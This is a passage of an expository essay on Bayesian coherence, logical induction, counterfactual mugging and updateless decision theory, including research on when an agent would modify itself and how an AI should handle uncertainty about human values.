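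Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, and separately Anna Mahtani, have argued that a new idea can reasonably change the relative odds of old ones. Suppose a museum guard finds a broken window. Nothing is missing, so he gives a credence of 0.8 to a bird having broken it and 0.2 to a burglar. Then it occurs to him for the first time that a thief might take a painting and hang a copy in its place. A burglar now seems much more likely relative to a bird than before, although the guard has observed nothing new.

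A defender could reply that the guard had meant "a burglar" to cover only one who leaves an empty frame. The careful thief is then a new possibility, and the odds between a bird and a careless thief need not change. That reply works here, but the guard then can't apply the rule until he has decided what his old credences were about. If he had never thought of copies, there may be no fact of the matter.

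Savage avoided such problems by restricting his theory to what he called small worlds. He contrasted the proverbs "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory is for people who can look before they leap, by considering in advance everything they might learn and what they would do about it. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory anywhere else, and complains that most later Bayesians have done so.

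Binmore reads a prior as the result of a long process of adjustment. A person makes snap judgments about what she would believe after various discoveries, notices that they conflict, and revises them until they are consistent. Savage did this himself when Maurice Allais caught him in an inconsistency in Paris. Once she has finished, she has no reason to depart from Bayes' rule, because she has already thought about every surprise. If she hasn't, she may have good reason to think again, as Ruth had when it occurred to her that the champion might throw the race. It would be silly, for example, to blame Isaac Newton for failing to consider that speeds near the speed of light don't simply add up.

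Binmore compares the mistake to doing geometry as if the Earth were flat. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to 180 degrees, as far as anyone can measure, but those of a triangle drawn across an ocean add up to more. Expected utility theory may likewise be exactly right for roulette and wrong for science. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, adds that people construct their small worlds instead of finding them ready-made. Analyzing a decision by expected utility means arguing that it resembles a gambler's decision in a game of chance, and this analogy is only sometimes convincing.

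Under this restriction, Hana, who has not examined all the consequences of the axioms of arithmetic, and the astronomers of 1859 no longer count against the theory. But the restriction also makes the theory much less useful, because these people need guidance about what to believe and the theory no longer provides it.

### Degrees of incoherence

Perhaps Hana should admit that she is incoherent. De Finetti's test treats everyone who violates the axioms alike, but someone whose credences fail to add up because she rounded them to ten decimal places is surely less incoherent than someone who rounded them to one. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane have worked since the late 1990s on how to measure degrees of incoherence.

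They divide the loss that a bookie can guarantee by the amount at risk. Suppose a bettor has credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 in three horses, one of which must win. A bookie sells her a $1 ticket on each. She pays $1.50 and collects $1, so she is sure to lose 50 cents of the $1.50 she could have lost, a rate of 1/3. In general, if her credences add up to some number q greater than 1, the highest rate of sure loss is

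(q − 1) / q.

Ruth's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather give a rate of 1/6, so by this measure she was half as incoherent as the horse bettor. The bookie may prefer to divide by the amount *he* has at risk. If he sells only the first two tickets, he takes in $1.30 and pays out at most $1. He gains at least 30 cents while risking 40 cents on one ticket and 30 cents on the other, so the rate is 3/7.

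For claims about mathematics, a third measure works better. If Hana has a credence of 0.01 in something impossible, she will pay a cent for a $1 ticket on it and is sure to lose the whole cent. Her rate of loss, as a share of what she paid, would be 100%, and it would still be 100% if her credence were one in a million. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore divide the loss by the size of the prize instead. Her degree of incoherence about a single mathematical claim is then the distance between her credence and the truth. The sixth decimal of pi is a 2, so if her credence in that is 0.1, her degree of incoherence is 0.9. If she raises her credence to 0.999, her incoherence falls to 0.001.

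She can do this by simulation, as the statistician did, but without a Stooge. She knows she is estimating 2/π and admits that being unsure of its value is incoherent, but she still spreads her credence over its possible values. She then picks random points in the circle and applies Bayes' rule to the results. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that, under fairly ordinary conditions, her credences will almost surely concentrate on the true value and her incoherence will shrink to zero.

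They also show that Bayes' rule can help someone who remains incoherent. Suppose the horse bettor must price a ticket that pays $1 if the third horse wins and refunds its price if the second one does. The usual formula for conditional probability gives 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 25 cents, and that price doesn't increase her rate of sure loss.

This advice is more practical than the axioms alone, which don't distinguish an incoherent person's better next steps from worse ones. But Hana can't use the method to choose which calculation to do. She would need hundreds of trillions of random points to find six decimals of pi that way, while a few terms of a well-chosen series would give her the same digits in minutes.

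### Prices that no quick trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues relax the Dutch book standard in another way by limiting the bookie. They imagine a stock market with a share for every sentence of a formal language. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents represents a credence of 0.1. Each day, a slow, reliable process proves more theorems, and the reasoner publishes new prices.

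Traders then buy and sell at those prices. Each follows a strategy computable in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. To value a trader's holdings on a given day, we consider every way of marking sentences true or false that fits the theorems proved so far and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its total gains, valued in all these ways on all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices.

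Suppose the reasoner charges 20 cents for "the nth digit of pi is a 7" whenever n is large. A trader could sell one such share, wait until the digit is known, and then sell another. If about one digit in ten is a 7, the trader will gain an average of 10 cents a share. By staking only a small part of its funds each time, it can never lose more than the dollar it began with, while its winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor can't keep making this mistake, so its price must approach 10 cents. If there is no quick way to predict the digits, this standard eventually requires Hana's credence of 0.1, which the probability axioms prohibit.

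Someone who has calculated the 87,653rd digit can still win up to 90 cents from the reasoner. The standard allows this because the gain is limited and happens once. It rules out only mistakes that a quick strategy could profit from forever.

It is not obvious that any computable prices could satisfy this standard, since there are infinitely many traders to guard against. The proof constructs some roughly as follows:

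1. List all the polynomial-time traders, and let one more of them into the market each day.
2. Give each trader a limited budget, so that none can run up unlimited losses.
3. Add up all their orders, as if a single "supertrader" had placed them.
4. Set the day's prices so that the supertrader has nothing it wants to buy or sell.

The last step works because each trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change. If the supertrader would buy a share at 20 cents and sell it at 60, there is a price in between at which it does neither. A fixed-point theorem extends this to many shares at once. The supertrader then makes practically no trades, so it gains practically nothing. No single trader can gain without limit either, because if one could, the supertrader could too. *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher, 2017) outlines the construction, which works whatever process supplies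 the theorems.

Garrabrant and colleagues aimed at only two of their seventeen features, that the procedure be computable and that no quick trader can exploit it. They proved that ten others follow. The main ones are these:

- Prices settle down over time, and the prices they approach are coherent, with every theorem at $1 and every refuted sentence at nothing.
- The reasoner learns patterns before it can prove the individual cases. For example, if a program can't output both 0 and 1 on the same input, the prices of those two claims will come to add up to no more than $1, even for inputs on which nobody has yet run the program.
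- Where it can find no pattern, it learns the right frequencies, as with the digits of pi.
- It doesn't become certain of anything that its axioms neither prove nor refute.
- It comes to know its own current prices, and to trust its future prices more than its present ones.

The last of these is surprising after what Contrary did. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price were well below 50 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying it, and if the price were well above, the sentence would be false and they would profit by selling it. Over a long series of such sentences, a logical inductor's prices approach 50 cents, and no quick trader can reliably tell which side of 50 they fall on.

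These guarantees all concern the long run. We could replace a logical inductor's prices on the first billion days with nonsense and it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited gains in a limited time. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* describes it as a prediction market in which every possible polynomial-time trader takes part, and calls it "extremely slow". It also provides no way to choose what to think about, so it can't help Hana decide whether her ticket is worth a calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues call the Mercury case unclear. A trader with a new theory makes no profit from explaining theorems that the market has already priced at $1, much as Bayes' theorem gave general relativity no credit for an orbit that everyone already knew.

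### A limit to approach, or a different activity

We can read these results as showing that coherence is a limit that real reasoners approach. A logical inductor's credences become coherent in the limit, and Hana can use simulation to make her incoherence as small as she likes. On Pettigrew's account, the less effort thinking takes, the closer a rational person must come to logical omniscience. We might compare coherence to frictionless motion, which physics students learn about before they add friction.

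Richard Ngo rejects this picture in his 2020 essay "Against strong Bayesianism". He objects to treating the ideal Bayesian as a guide to how less capable agents reason, though not to Bayesian statistics. He compares the ideal Bayesian to Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that looks up all its answers in a gigantic table. If the table somehow held the best action for anything Blockhead might observe in the next million years, Blockhead would behave perfectly, but nobody would learn how to think by studying it, because it doesn't think. Ngo argues that an ideal Bayesian is similar because it would have to simulate every possible universe to include every hypothesis. He sees this as a different activity from reasoning, even though it gives the same results when computing power is unlimited.

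For digits of pi, the first view seems right. The more Hana calculates, the closer her credences come to the coherent ones, and the better she will do. But she has to calculate to get there. An omniscient agent gives one digit a credence of 1 and the other nine a credence of 0. If Hana imitated that certainty by picking a digit at random, her total Brier penalty over the ten possibilities would average 1.8, compared with 0.9 if she gave each digit a credence of 0.1. She would also be wrong nine times in ten, and so no more coherent than before.

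Ngo's view fits the case of Mercury better. Astronomers spent more than fifty years without the right theory, and they could not have found it by making their credences in hidden planets and dust clouds more coherent. Someone had to think of a new theory, which an ideal Bayesian never does because it has every theory from the start. Logical induction doesn't account for this step either, because it also succeeds by trying every strategy on an endless list.

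Scientists don't always treat an inconsistency as urgent, even when they know where it is. Binmore points out that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap. Physicists would like to remove the contradiction, but in the meantime they keep both theories, because each makes very accurate predictions in its own domain and discarding either would leave them knowing less about the world.

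## An agent that never updates: counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

Omega, the imaginary predictor that won Bob's money, asks Greta for $100. It explains that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would hand over $100 on tails. Omega never lies, and its predictions are always right. Greta had not heard of the offer before the toss, and Omega will not come back.

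Vladimir Nesov introduced this puzzle in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Before the toss, a policy of paying on tails was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. But the coin has landed tails, so paying now would simply cost Greta $100. If she conditionalizes and then maximizes expected utility, she will refuse. Yet if someone had told her about the offer the day before, she would gladly have signed a contract that forced her to pay.

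Nora had no such conflict over her coin, because nothing she would have done after heads affected what she got after tails. In Greta's case, what she gets after one result depends on what Omega predicts she would do after the other. She must therefore choose between carrying out the plan that was best by her prior and doing what is best by her current credences.

One reader of Nesov's post suggested a more ordinary case. A company sells $100 lottery tickets with a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left, one of which must win. Greta is out, so her neighbor buys one for her with his own money. It loses, and he asks her for $100. Most people would probably pay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But Greta also has a friendship to protect and may want him to do the same again, and neither reason applies in Omega's case.

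Threats have a similar structure. Suppose Greta warns a thief that she will hunt him down if he robs her, and he robs her anyway. Hunting him down would now only cost her more, so standard game theory tells her to let it go. But a thief who can predict this has no reason to fear her. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, it may be worth being someone who follows through, if thieves rarely rob such people. (LessWrong is the online forum where Nesov and many of the others in this debate published their work.)

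### Choosing a policy by the prior

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), on which Greta should pay. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best by its prior and keeps to it whatever it later observes. UDT differs from evidential decision theory in what it treats as given. Let u be the agent's utility, o what it has observed, and E the expected value under its prior.

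- Evidential decision theory chooses the action a with the highest E(u | I observe o and do a).
- UDT 1.0 chooses the action a with the highest E(u | I would do a if I observed o).
- UDT 1.1 chooses the policy π with the highest E(u | my policy is π), and then does whatever π prescribes for o.

Under the first rule, Greta takes it as given that the coin landed tails, so paying is worth −$100. Under the other two, she averages over heads and tails, so paying is worth $4,950.

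Dai pictured the agent as a program and the world as a larger program that runs it, perhaps in several places. Omega's prediction is one of those places, because Omega works out what Greta's program would do on tails. Her decision determines what her program does everywhere it runs, including in the prediction Omega would have made if the coin had landed heads.

An updateless agent still responds to what it sees, and often acts just like a Bayesian. In one of Dai's examples, it must predict the color of each ball drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls, and it earns a logarithmic score. The best policy is to give the proportion of red among the remaining balls as the probability that the next ball is red. The agent therefore starts at 1/2 and moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red, as conditionalization requires. The two approaches lead to different actions only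 in cases like Omega's, where an agent's response to one observation affects what it gets after another.

Dai soon found that UDT 1.0 could fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose we toss a coin, show the agent the result, and offer it a choice of $10 or $20. We also simulate what it would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and if the two choices differ, it gets nothing. A UDT 1.0 agent that is 90% sure it would have taken $10 in the other case, whatever it chooses in this one, expects $9 from taking the $10 and $2 from taking the $20, so it takes the $10. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and chooses "always take $20", which is worth $20.

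### No reason to rewrite itself

If Omega has told Greta about the game in advance, and she expects to refuse to pay after tails, she has a reason to bind herself before the toss. A person might do this by signing a contract, and an AI system might do it by editing its own code. Such edits would worry anyone who had built the system to be safe, because the edited version might not be. An agent that already follows the policy it would have committed to seems to have no need to bind itself.

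Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove this for UDT 1.1. Imagine a robot that uses a soldering iron to rewire itself so that it will have to pay Omega. Another robot only pretends to use the iron, but pays Omega anyway. From the outside, their behavior is identical. For any policy π, let eff(π) be the policy that produces the same outward behavior without any self-modification. The proof assumes Policy Fairness:

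if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | my policy is π₁) = E(u | my policy is π₂).

An agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it decides. It may lose reward for walking east, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python.

Let π be any policy that involves self-modification. The policy eff(π) has the same outward behavior as π but involves no self-modification. By Policy Fairness, the two have the same expected utility. So no self-modifying policy can be better than every policy without self-modification, and UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy.

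Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses in one enormous calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust or distrust. A realistic agent has to do some of its thinking when a situation arises, and it can't know in advance what it will conclude. They therefore prove two further theorems for UDT 1.0. One assumes that the agent never gets stuck in a coordination problem like the choice between $10 and $20, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". In the other, the agent knows the rule by which it will choose but not what it will choose. That theorem covers only modifications that change a single response, and it requires that the agent not underestimate how good its best later choice will be. They compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

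All of these theorems measure utility by the agent's own prior, so they show only that a UDT agent is content with itself. An agent with an absurd prior may be just as content as one with a sensible prior.

### The same coin every week

Greta pays Omega, but a week later it comes back after all and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have brought her $10,000 every week in which it predicted that she would have paid on tails. Omega will keep coming back to ask for money forever.

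Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) uses this story to test how far people will follow UDT. Under Greta's prior, each weekly payment adds $4,950 in expected value, so if she should pay once, she should pay every week. After 100 weeks she will have given Omega $10,000 because of a coin toss that went against her long ago. Demski suspects that many people who would pay in the first week would feel like fools by then.

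A defender of UDT can answer that nothing relevant has changed since the first week. That seems right, but then anyone who finds the hundredth payment absurd has some reason to doubt the first.

Omega can also use a binary digit of pi instead of the coin. If Greta has not calculated the digit, her credence that it is a 1 may reasonably be 0.5, just as Hana's credence in a 7 was 0.1. Suppose Omega asks for money because the digit is a 0. Greta can now do the calculation and see that it could not have been a 1. If she is updateless about mathematics as well as about coins, she will keep paying every week to benefit herself in a case she knows is logically impossible.

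### Lizard World

UDT recommends paying Omega only if Greta's prior contains nothing else that bears on the decision. In another of Demski's examples, she starts with credence 0.5 that she will live on Earth and 0.5 that she will live in Lizard World. The lizards admire people who act on their current credences and give a large reward to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega on Earth.

Greta finds herself on Earth, and Omega asks her for $100. By her prior, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × R, where R is the lizards' reward. So she refuses if R is more than $4,950, although she is now certain that she will never meet a lizard. A smaller credence in Lizard World doesn't remove the problem if the reward can be larger. At a credence of 0.01, a reward of just over $490,050 is enough to make her refuse.

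A commenter on Nesov's post had made a similar objection with a being called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If Greta expects to meet one or the other, she should adopt a policy of paying Omega only if her credence in meeting No-mega is below about one third. Once she meets Omega, an ordinary Bayesian would consider No-mega irrelevant, but her updateless policy still depends on how likely she once thought meeting No-mega was.

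Greta could avoid such cases if her prior contained only Earth and Omega. But a real agent has to learn where it is and what it faces, so it needs a broad prior, which contains many strange worlds. People say that UDT "solves" counterfactual mugging because they describe the problem and then give the agent a prior that matches it. Demski objects that this assumes the learning has already happened, although UDT doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on what it learns.

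Unlike Vera and the dogmatic AIXI, Greta has made all the observations she needs, and her current credences are correct. But she still acts to benefit someone in Lizard World.

Demski imagines an objector who says that UDT departs from what is best on Earth only when it has a good reason. Demski replies that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior is good. The objector answers that an agent must trust its own prior, because it calculates that no other beliefs would serve it better. Strict propriety does imply that the agent will reach this result, but only for rival beliefs that it can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has seen more, even if she doesn't know what they are. Reflection also allows her to expect her later beliefs to be better than her present ones. An agent can therefore doubt that its prior should govern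 everything it ever does.

### How far back do commitments reach?

Cole Wyeth draws a more general conclusion in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025). He accepts the usual arguments for coherent credences and for conditionalization, and thinks people who reflect long enough on a problem should hope to end up with consistent beliefs. But he thinks UDT takes the demand for consistency so far that it conflicts with learning, and that UDT recommends behavior no sensible designer would want.

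His first difficulty is which prior the agent should use. UDT requires an agent to keep every commitment it would have made at some earlier time, and updateless decision theorists disagree about how early. On the strongest version, that time is before the agent existed, since others may have studied its code when deciding whether to create it. But an agent that reasons from that point can't use anything it has learned about the universe, only what it could work out by pure reason.

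Two updateless agents can see the same evidence, reach the same credences, and still act differently forever because one started with a high credence in Lizard World. So Wyeth's usual defense of Bayesian theory, that different priors tend to converge, doesn't help here.

The difficulty grows if the agent is also updateless about mathematics. Dai's theory is more uniform because it treats mathematical uncertainty much like any other kind. But an agent that makes an arithmetic mistake may then keep following a bad policy based on it, even after finding the mistake. Wyeth thinks this danger is much easier to see when people imagine building a robot that works this way than when they compare policies in the abstract.

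One defense is that the strange worlds are real. Dai suggested that a general decision theory should by default consider every mathematical structure, since we can't rule out that all of them exist. In that case, Greta's payments might benefit someone. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe in such a multiverse, and doubts that any practical agent could form preferences about all of it. He adds that within our universe, agents who cared only about it would probably outcompete those who made sacrifices for other universes. He also finds it odd to judge agents from a standpoint that ignores all observations of the agents around us, since people formed the concept of an agent from those observations.

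### Evidential decision theory for policies

Greta could instead treat her commitments as if she had made them when she already knew the basic facts about her world. Wyeth argues that she couldn't actually have made them all then, because no one can think through every possible commitment at once. He therefore sees retroactive commitments as partly a way of coping with limited computing power.

His own suggestion is to apply evidential decision theory to policies. The agent uses everything it knows now to choose a policy for the future, and then binds itself to that policy. It chooses the π with the highest

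E(u | everything I know now, and my policy from now on is π).

If Omega explains the game on Monday and tosses the coin on Tuesday, Greta will commit herself on Monday and pay if the coin lands tails. If she first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, she will refuse. If Omega returns every week to ask about that same toss, she will refuse every time. But if it tosses a new coin each week, she will refuse at most once before committing to pay in future. This seems close to what a prudent person would do.

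Wyeth admits the proposal is untidy. An agent that could modify itself freely might start doing so as soon as it was switched on, when it knew almost nothing, and then it would have most of the problems of UDT. It could at least use whatever mathematics it knew at the time of each change. But it would have reason to keep changing itself, and after many changes it might follow a policy that nobody could understand. He thinks designers shouldn't give a new agent the means to modify itself unless they can safely undo the changes and restart it. He also leaves open a solution within UDT, such as a prior under which nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is wise enough to make them.

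Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions, one about the best policy and the other about the best action. The essay *coherent care* attributes this view to Daniel Herrmann and similar ones to Wyeth and William MacAskill. The view explains why both calculations about Omega can be correct. But Greta has to either hand over the money or keep it, so she still needs to know which question should decide her choice.

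### Racing to commit

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on a version of UDT for mathematical uncertainty, thinks every agent faces a trade-off. If it lets its actions depend on what it learns, it can respond better to the world, but others can take advantage of its responses.

In the game of Chicken, Greta and another driver speed toward each other. Suppose that if only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other loses nothing, and that each loses 10 if they crash. If the other driver knows that Greta will swerve whenever he goes straight, he will go straight. If she can commit to going straight before he commits to anything, he will have to swerve. So she has a reason to commit before she has learned much about him.

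Suppose she has a credence of 0.05 that he has already committed. She then expects to lose 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 by committing, compared with 1 by swerving, so she commits. He reasons the same way about her, and they crash. Each chose the best policy according to their own prior, but either would have avoided the crash by responding to what the other had done.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose unpublished ideas on decision theory prompted Dai's proposal, objected that this gets updatelessness wrong. He argued that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the agent must still use its prior to decide which information its actions may depend on. No rule for this works for every prior, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

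Another commenter suggested that Greta could make bullying unprofitable without always crashing. If the drivers tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would lose 0.5 on average. A driver who insists on going straight loses more than that if Greta also goes straight more than 5% of the time, so she could deter him while rarely crashing. Soto answered that the other driver may have a different idea of what is fair, and may be prepared to punish her for acting on hers. That seems a real obstacle, though agents who know something about each other might often overcome it.

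A popular compromise is to be updateless about observations but not about calculations. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, proposes such a split in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. She thinks no agent can both learn and be perfectly updateless, and compares this to the problem of traps. Her proposal is that agents rely on their priors about physics and learn about logic in the ordinary way. Greta would then pay when the mugging depends on a coin flip, but not when it depends on a digit of pi she has already calculated.

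This split avoids the strangest payments and never gives an agent a reason to commit before it has finished thinking. It does not by itself solve Lizard World, which involves a mistake about physics. Kosoy believes the formal condition behind her proposal would also make an agent stop acting on old mistakes of that kind, but she has not proved it. Soto doubts anyone can draw a sharp line between the two kinds of information, and adds that other agents may still gain by ignoring it.

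Demski and colleagues would rather treat mathematics and observation the same way, although they call the prior of an agent with limited computing power, such as a logical inductor, "terrible". They hope to find an agent that acts as if it had updated whenever doing so benefits it, and they illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging that has smaller stakes.

Suppose Omega asks for $10 on tails and pays $100 on heads. The coin may have any bias, and Greta's prior treats every bias as equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega shows her ten practice tosses, which all land tails. By Laplace's rule, her credence in tails is now 11/12. Whether she should pay depends on how Omega makes its prediction:

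- If Omega predicts what she would do after seeing those ten tails, paying costs her 11/12 × $10 and earns her 1/12 × $100, a loss of about 83 cents on average. She should refuse.
- If Omega instead averages over everything the practice tosses might have shown her, she should pay whatever she has seen.

An updateless agent takes evidence into account when Omega does so in making its prediction. An agent that treated its own calculations the same way would be useful, but no one knows how to specify one, partly because it is unclear what should count as an "observation" when an agent is only thinking.

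### Revising the prior

An updateless agent also needs a way to respond to ideas it has never had before. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish two ways. A closed-minded agent ignores the new idea and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had if it had thought of the idea at the start, then follows the policy that is best according to that prior.

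Let's return to Chicken, but suppose the other driver can predict Greta perfectly. She plans to go straight whatever happens, expecting him to foresee this and swerve. But he goes straight. It occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. If she is closed-minded, she keeps going and crashes. If she is open-minded, she considers what credence she should have given to crazy drivers from the beginning. Her expected loss is 10 times that credence with a policy of going straight, and 1 with a policy of swerving. So she swerves if the credence is above 0.1.

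A normal driver can exploit this. If he foresees that she will think of crazy drivers when he goes straight, he will go straight, and she will swerve. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy, even though others can then sometimes exploit the agent.

An open-minded agent is still updateless about the ideas it already has. Suppose Greta decides that her credence in crazy drivers should have been 0.05. Her best policy is to go straight whatever happens. A normal driver would have predicted that and swerved, so if the other driver keeps coming, she can be certain that he is crazy. Even then, her policy requires her to go straight and crash into him.

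Demski therefore proposes a condition called Eventual Learning, which makes an agent update after a delay. At each time t, the agent follows UDT with the credences it would have had at some earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. Suppose Greta always uses her credences from a year ago. If Omega keeps asking about one old toss, she will pay for a year and then stop. If it tosses a new coin each week, her year-old credences never reflect the latest result, so she keeps paying on tails.

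| Case | Evidential decision theory for policies | UDT | Eventual Learning with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One old coin, first heard of after tails | Never pays | Pays forever | Pays for a year, then stops |
| A new coin each week | Pays, except perhaps the first time | Always pays on tails | Always pays on tails |
| A new coin each week, with a generous Lizard World in the prior | Pays, except perhaps the first time | Never pays | Refuses for a year, then pays |

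(The last row assumes that Greta knows from the start of the year that she is on Earth.)

Eventual Learning seems to give sensible results here, but it violates dynamic consistency. In the first week, Greta can foresee that she will stop paying for the old coin, and by her prior she would like to prevent it. The theory also doesn't determine how long the delay should be. Demski presents the condition only to show how easily UDT can fail to learn, not as a requirement of rationality.

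One could instead keep UDT but allow only priors under which distant possibilities eventually stop affecting an agent's decisions. Demski's imagined objector replies that the world might really contain an Omega who never stops coming, and such a prior would then be a delusion. The objector also argues that any agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself. In 2024 Demski could answer that nobody had proved that UDT agents lack such a reason. The theorem about UDT 1.1 has since weakened that answer, though it doesn't solve the problem of bad priors.

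Demski's most persuasive argument concerns an AI system built to use people's own prior. Its designers have narrowed that prior to two candidates and can't tell which is right, but the AI will be able to. Suppose an updateless agent that kept weighing both equally would cause a catastrophe, as judged by the right prior. The designers would surely want the AI to find out which prior is right and use that one. People are not certain of their own priors either, so the same argument applies to them. This gives an agent a reason to change the prior it uses without simply conditionalizing on everything it sees.

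### Puppies and rainbows

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) applies the same idea to values. Suppose designers are about to switch on a very powerful AI. They are sure that people value either puppies or rainbows, with credence 0.5 in each. The AI will discover which is true within seconds. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Any other outcome is worth 0.

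The AI uses the designers' prior to choose its policy. The results depend on whether each set of values applies only to the world in which people hold it or to both worlds.

| Policy | Values cover one world | Values cover both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people do not value | 0 | 95 |
| Make whichever people value | 95 | 95 |

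In the middle column, UDT chooses the policy that everyone would want. In the last column, puppy lovers also care about how many puppies the AI *would* have made if people had valued rainbows, and rainbow lovers care about rainbows in the same way. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". Always making rainbows is now worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, the highest figure, so UDT makes rainbows even after it learns that people value puppies.

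A person could hold such values, though they may sound far-fetched, by caring about what happens in simulations or mathematical structures, some of which might describe the other world. Demski therefore doesn't want to rule these values out, and proposes treating the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation.

Economists' standard tool for this is the Nash bargaining solution. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if they fail to agree, and the solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski had applied a rough version to Omega's offer. Greta has $500, and Omega will make the offer five times, all on the same coin toss. She maximizes the product of what she would end up with on heads and on tails. If she agrees twice, she would have $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails, for a product of 6,150,000.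 Agreeing three times gives 6,100,000, and agreeing every time gives 0, because she would have nothing left on tails. So she agrees twice, whereas UDT would agree all five times. Demski calls this analysis hand-wavy, because on tails Greta has nothing to gain from any bargain with Omega.

*Geometric UDT* uses a better fallback, which is what the AI would do if it updated in the ordinary way. In the last column, ordinary updating gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Always making rainbows would give the puppy hypothesis nothing, so the fallback rules out that deal. In this example, neither hypothesis can get more without the other getting less, so the AI makes whichever people value. In other cases, a trade could improve on the fallback for both. For instance, the AI might make a few rainbows in the puppy world in return for more puppies in the rainbow world.

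By the complete class theorem, a policy chosen this way still maximizes expected utility for some prior, though perhaps not the one the designers hold. Here, a credence of 10/19 in puppies would make all four policies equally good.

Demski acknowledges a serious flaw in the proposal. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product of the gains can never rise above zero, even for a change that would benefit every other hypothesis. A broad prior over values would contain many such pairs.

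One commenter objected that always making rainbows is correct in the last column. If both sets of values cover both worlds equally, it doesn't matter which world we are in, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski replied that this depends on what the 0.5 stands for. If people care equally about puppies and rainbows, the AI should make rainbows. If the 0.5 instead expresses uncertainty about what people truly value, they have reason to want an AI that serves their true values, whatever those are. The commenter thought that values covering both worlds remove this difference, and Demski partly agreed.

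The objection is right if we accept the prior. But always making rainbows yields either 200 or 0 by people's true values, while making whichever they value guarantees at least 90. The gamble is better by only 5 on average when the credence in puppies is 0.5, and the advantage disappears if that credence is 10/19, or about 0.53. Few people could state a credence about human values that precisely, so it seems unwise to build an AI that would stake everything on it and never reconsider.
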